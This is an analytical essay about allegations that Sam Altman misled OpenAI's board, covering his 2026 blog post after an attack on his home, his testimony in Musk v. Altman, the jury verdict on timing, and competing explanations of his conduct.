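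Altman also says that his views on the dangers of AI have developed as circumstances changed. Farrow said that Altman argues this "not totally unfairly." Marantz was harsher, saying of Altman's old warnings and his present optimism that "either you were lying then or you're lying now." Remnick raised the possibility that Altman had changed his mind. Marantz replied that Altman had not pointed to any new research and had instead redefined the problem. "Alignment" used to mean ensuring that a superintelligent machine would not kill everyone, but Altman has recently used it to cover things like social-media feeds that tempt people to waste time.

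Farrow found Altman resistant to looking inward, and someone close to Altman told the reporters that he seemed to have no self-doubt. But Altman does know what people say about him. He didn't want to discuss one painful episode from his youth because he thought readers would see it as a manipulative play for sympathy. By that stage, his critics were likely to see a tactic whether he spoke openly about a hard experience or kept silent.

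### The blog post

At 3.45 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. According to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, the attacker was a 20-year-old man who then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that gunfire followed within three days, and that the authorities attributed the firebombing to hatred of AI. OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with it.

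Altman published his post that afternoon, between the two incidents, with a photograph of his family that he hoped would discourage the next attacker. Without naming the New Yorker piece, he called it "incendiary". He wrote that someone had warned him it made things more dangerous for him, and that he had brushed this aside. He wrote that he was now awake in the night, angry, and thinking that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

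Altman did not quite blame the reporters, but many readers would have linked the article to the suspect's actions. The evidence for that link is thin. The suspect had reportedly published anti-AI writing of his own, and someone hostile to AI would not have needed the article to learn who runs OpenAI.

Further down, Altman wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He said this had led to a huge mess for the company, called himself a flawed person, and apologised to people he had hurt.

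This is the closest Altman has come to accepting some blame for the Blip, and it is fairly vague. "Handling myself badly" could refer to his attempt to get Toner off the board, what he told the directors about the safety reviews, or the campaign he ran from his house after the firing. A director who thought he had lied to her and a friend who thought he had only been tactless could both agree with the statement. He was due in court within weeks, where Musk's lawyers would have read out anything more specific.

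The post also contains a counterexample to Altman's description of himself as someone who avoids conflict. Just before expressing regret about this, he said he was proud of having "held the line" when Musk, his biggest donor, demanded control of OpenAI. Altman could therefore have an unpleasant conversation when he thought it mattered enough. But people who dislike conflict sometimes manage this, and he may have found Musk easier to refuse than colleagues he saw every day.

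Platformer's columnist sympathized with Altman over the attack but was unconvinced by his appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric", since Altman had spent a decade warning that AI might end humanity. The columnist also observed that Altman "excels at reassuring you that he is on your side", though he wholeheartedly agreed with many lines in Altman's post. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

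### The cross-examination

Musk v. Altman went to trial in Oakland in late April, about three weeks after the article appeared. Musk wanted Altman removed and as much as $150 billion transferred to OpenAI's nonprofit. His side presented its case first, so the jury heard Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever before Altman testified on 12 May.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, first asked Altman about Musk's claim that he had "stolen the charity" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), then took him through the company's early years. Altman testified that Musk had first suggested taking 90 percent of the equity in a for-profit OpenAI, according to Hairsine's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (2026). When his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to control of the company after his death, he said it might pass to his children.

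At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Asked whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," OPB reported. He said he had heard people call him a liar. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo pointed out that this was not the question, and Altman said, "I do not think so."

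Altman's answers sounded evasive, but the questions had no good answer, because a claim to be completely trustworthy sounds vain and any hesitation makes headlines. He admitted that he had not always told the truth, as most honest people would have to, and the admission reveals nothing about what he told his directors.

The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and that he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News. He also called the firing an "incredible betrayal", a very different tone from the apology he had published a month earlier.

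That reply is about his intentions, so it could be true even if he told the directors things that were untrue, for example about how many GPT-4 features the safety panel had approved, as long as he believed them or had not thought carefully. This makes it very hard to disprove, because a document that shows a statement was false rarely shows what the speaker was trying to do.

Molo listed the four former insiders who had accused Altman under oath and asked whether he agreed with their assessments. Altman said that he was not aware of what they had said but that he did not agree with it, which is an odd combination. He may only have meant that he had not followed their testimony closely, though newspapers had been reporting it for days and his job depended on it.

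Molo did better with a narrower point, Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. In court, Altman confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, as Bloomberg Government reported. Altman can fairly say that he was talking about shares of his own. But the senators would probably have liked to know about the indirect interest, and he could have mentioned it briefly. The former directors described several of his omissions in much the same way.

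Molo also asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has invested. These companies include Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, which he chaired until recently, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate.

A trial exhibit from September 2017 predated all the complaints in Sutskever's memos. During the founders' negotiations that month, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not trust his judgments in the process. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it affected his political goals. Altman explained in court that he had been considering a run for governor of California.

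The 2017 message shows that Sutskever had doubts about Altman six years before the firing, so he did not invent them when he lost influence in 2023. Brockman, who knew Altman equally well, signed it too, but he later became Altman's closest ally and resigned in protest when the board fired Altman.

Altman also testified that at first he had been too angry and hurt to go back, and that one condition for returning was a board that was "stable" and "would work with me". Any chief executive would want that, but it supports Farrow's view that Altman had considerable say over who would supervise him. Molo noted that Altman now heads both the company and the foundation that oversees it, and asked whether he could fire himself if he misbehaved. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

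### Taylor and Nadella

OpenAI began calling its own witnesses on 11 May, starting with its chairman, Bret Taylor. He said "I think Sam has done a great job as CEO" and called Altman "forthright with me and the other board members", according to AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk, nobody has more to* (2026).

Taylor had praised Altman in print two years earlier, when half of his experience with him came from the months of the WilmerHale review. His opinion was more informative by 2026, because he had supervised Altman for two and a half years and it takes effort to stay on one's best behaviour for that long. But he was testifying for a defendant that he chaired, and saying that Altman had misled the board would have meant telling the jury that he had left such a man in charge. He was also speaking for colleagues who, by Farrow's account, are less confident in Altman than he is.

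Satya Nadella's testimony earlier the same day helped Altman in another way. Nadella said little about Altman's honesty but spoke at length about the old board's incompetence. He also said Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs so quickly because he feared they would start a new company or go to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as Courthouse News reported.

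The offer shows that Nadella valued Altman enough to hire him without knowing exactly what the directors had accused him of, but not that Nadella thought the accusations were false. A company can want to hire a gifted executive, and very much want to keep him from its competitors, without believing everything he says.

### How the sworn evidence compares with the article

The former insiders' testimony agrees with the article about the nature of the case against Altman. Marantz had found a pattern in the memos, and Toner told the court that the directors themselves had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior." Murati and Sutskever confirmed, under penalty of perjury, the substance of the memos' claims about how Altman dealt with his executives, and McCauley did the same for the claims about how he dealt with the board.

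The testimony answers the objection that the magazine might have exaggerated its sources' complaints or picked the angriest sentences from long and balanced conversations. The sources could have said in public that the article overstated their views, but they repeated its main charges. This doesn't prove that every episode happened as the article tells it, since the witnesses were largely the people whose documents and recollections it relied on. They were less supportive of the decision to fire Altman, which Murati had not wanted and Sutskever had come to regret.

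### Why the questioning was partisan

Musk's two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, were about money he had given years before the firing, so the lawyers were not trying to establish what had happened in November 2023. Altman denied having promised Musk that OpenAI would never set up a for-profit arm, so Musk's lawyer, Molo, needed the jurors to doubt Altman's word in general. The firing provided him with four witnesses for that purpose. He had little reason to explore whether Altman had meant to deceive or had only been careless, because evidence of carelessness would not have helped his case.

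OpenAI's lawyers wanted the jury to see Musk as a jealous competitor. Witnesses described him as hot-tempered and without the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Altman said that Musk had "abandoned us" and was now trying to beat OpenAI down out of jealousy, Newsday (2026) reported. These claims about Musk may be true, but they have no bearing on whether Altman told Toner the truth about a safety review.

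Shortly before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about a possible settlement, warning him that he and Altman "will be the most hated men in America". Musk evidently understood that the testimony could hurt them whatever the jury decided. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred most questions about the attorneys general's role in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, because it happened after Musk sued. The jurors therefore heard much more about how the old board had lost control of Altman than about who controls him now.

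Sutskever is probably the most useful witness, because his testimony hurt both sides. He confirmed his accusations against Altman, which helped Musk. He also said he knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and that merging it with Musk's car company, Tesla, "would kill a dream".

### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

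The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his case by trying to hire away its staff. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote, "The only question is WHEN they did it!", but the jury had not found that they did it.

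Neither the verdict nor the judge's ruling decided whether Altman had been honest with his directors or whether they were right to fire him in 2023. A verdict for Musk would not have settled those questions either, because his claims were about what the founders did with a charity. If Musk wins his appeal, a court may have to consider those claims again, but the old board's decision would still only be background.

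The verdict protected Altman's position, because Musk had asked the judge to remove him. Altman is still chief executive, although Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, told AP before the verdict that he doubted Altman would last in the job whatever happened in court.

### The rivals' dossiers

Altman has some reason to think people are out to get him. While reporting, Farrow received nearly a dozen calls from government officials, investors and competitors passing on lurid allegations about Altman's private life. People in the industry often repeated these to him as common knowledge. Farrow told Remnick that some of the material came in dossiers from Musk's intermediaries, some of whom Musk was paying.

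Farrow and Marantz found no evidence for the claims. Farrow also questioned Altman about them directly and thought he was being sincere. Musk declined an interview, though other intermediaries of his answered the magazine's fact-checkers.

Farrow complains that the dossiers make the real criticism harder to see. Someone who learns that one ugly story about Altman is baseless may reasonably doubt the next, even if it is a true one about a safety review. The dossiers are also a reason to be cautious about anything in the article that comes from an unnamed competitor. But they don't discredit the memos, which Sutskever wrote for the directors in 2023, the year before Musk's lawsuit, and has since sworn to in his own name.

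### Liar, people-pleaser or victim of amateurs

Gary Marcus, a writer who has argued since at least 2024 that nobody should trust Altman, thinks the article proves him right. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could help someone carry out a huge biological or cyber attack. Musk, who calls Altman a "liar" and a "swindler", also considers him dishonest and unfit for the job, as Sutskever did in the memos. Some of the critics Farrow interviewed went further and used words like "Machiavellian".

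Marcus's question is good because it doesn't depend on Altman's motives. Someone who gives an unreliable account of a safety test should not have the final say on it, whether he is scheming or merely agreeable. But OpenAI's safety committee can now block a release, so formally Altman doesn't have the final say. Marcus was also convinced before he read the article, and a reader who is already convinced can easily mistake misunderstandings for lies.

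Altman's own explanation is that he avoids conflict, and Farrow, who does not see him as a villain, mostly accepts it. But Farrow doesn't think this excuses Altman, because the habit is strong enough to affect his company and, given what the company makes, everyone else. Some of the critics Farrow interviewed aren't especially worried about AI but object on business grounds, because they think the head of such an important company can't keep giving people conflicting assurances.

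This explanation fits the quarrels among the researchers very well. It fits the GPT-4 features reasonably well, because telling a worried director that the safety panel has approved everything is an easy way to end an uncomfortable conversation. It fits the dispute over Toner's paper badly. If McCauley's account is right, Altman misrepresented her opinion to push a fellow director off the board, and people who dread conflict do not usually start one. He may have hoped that Toner would leave quietly and spare him the confrontation, but that would still have been a manoeuvre.

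Nadella blames the board. M.G. Siegler, a technology columnist, agrees with him in *Take Me Down to the "Amateur City"*, calling Nadella's remark "sort of a perfect encapsulation of the situation". In court, Altman also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. On this view, inexperienced people turned an ordinary management dispute into a crisis that nearly destroyed a valuable company.

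The second half of that is hard to deny, but the first half needs more support than Nadella or Siegler gives it. Executives everywhere quarrel over who is in charge, but it is unusual for a director to ask for a safety panel's records and find that the chief executive had described them wrongly. Nadella also could not judge how serious the dispute was, since by his own account the directors never told him what it was about.

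An inexperienced board could have mishandled the firing whether Altman was dishonest or was a well-meaning man who tells people what they want to hear. Sutskever evidently believes both that Altman lied and that the board was inexperienced.
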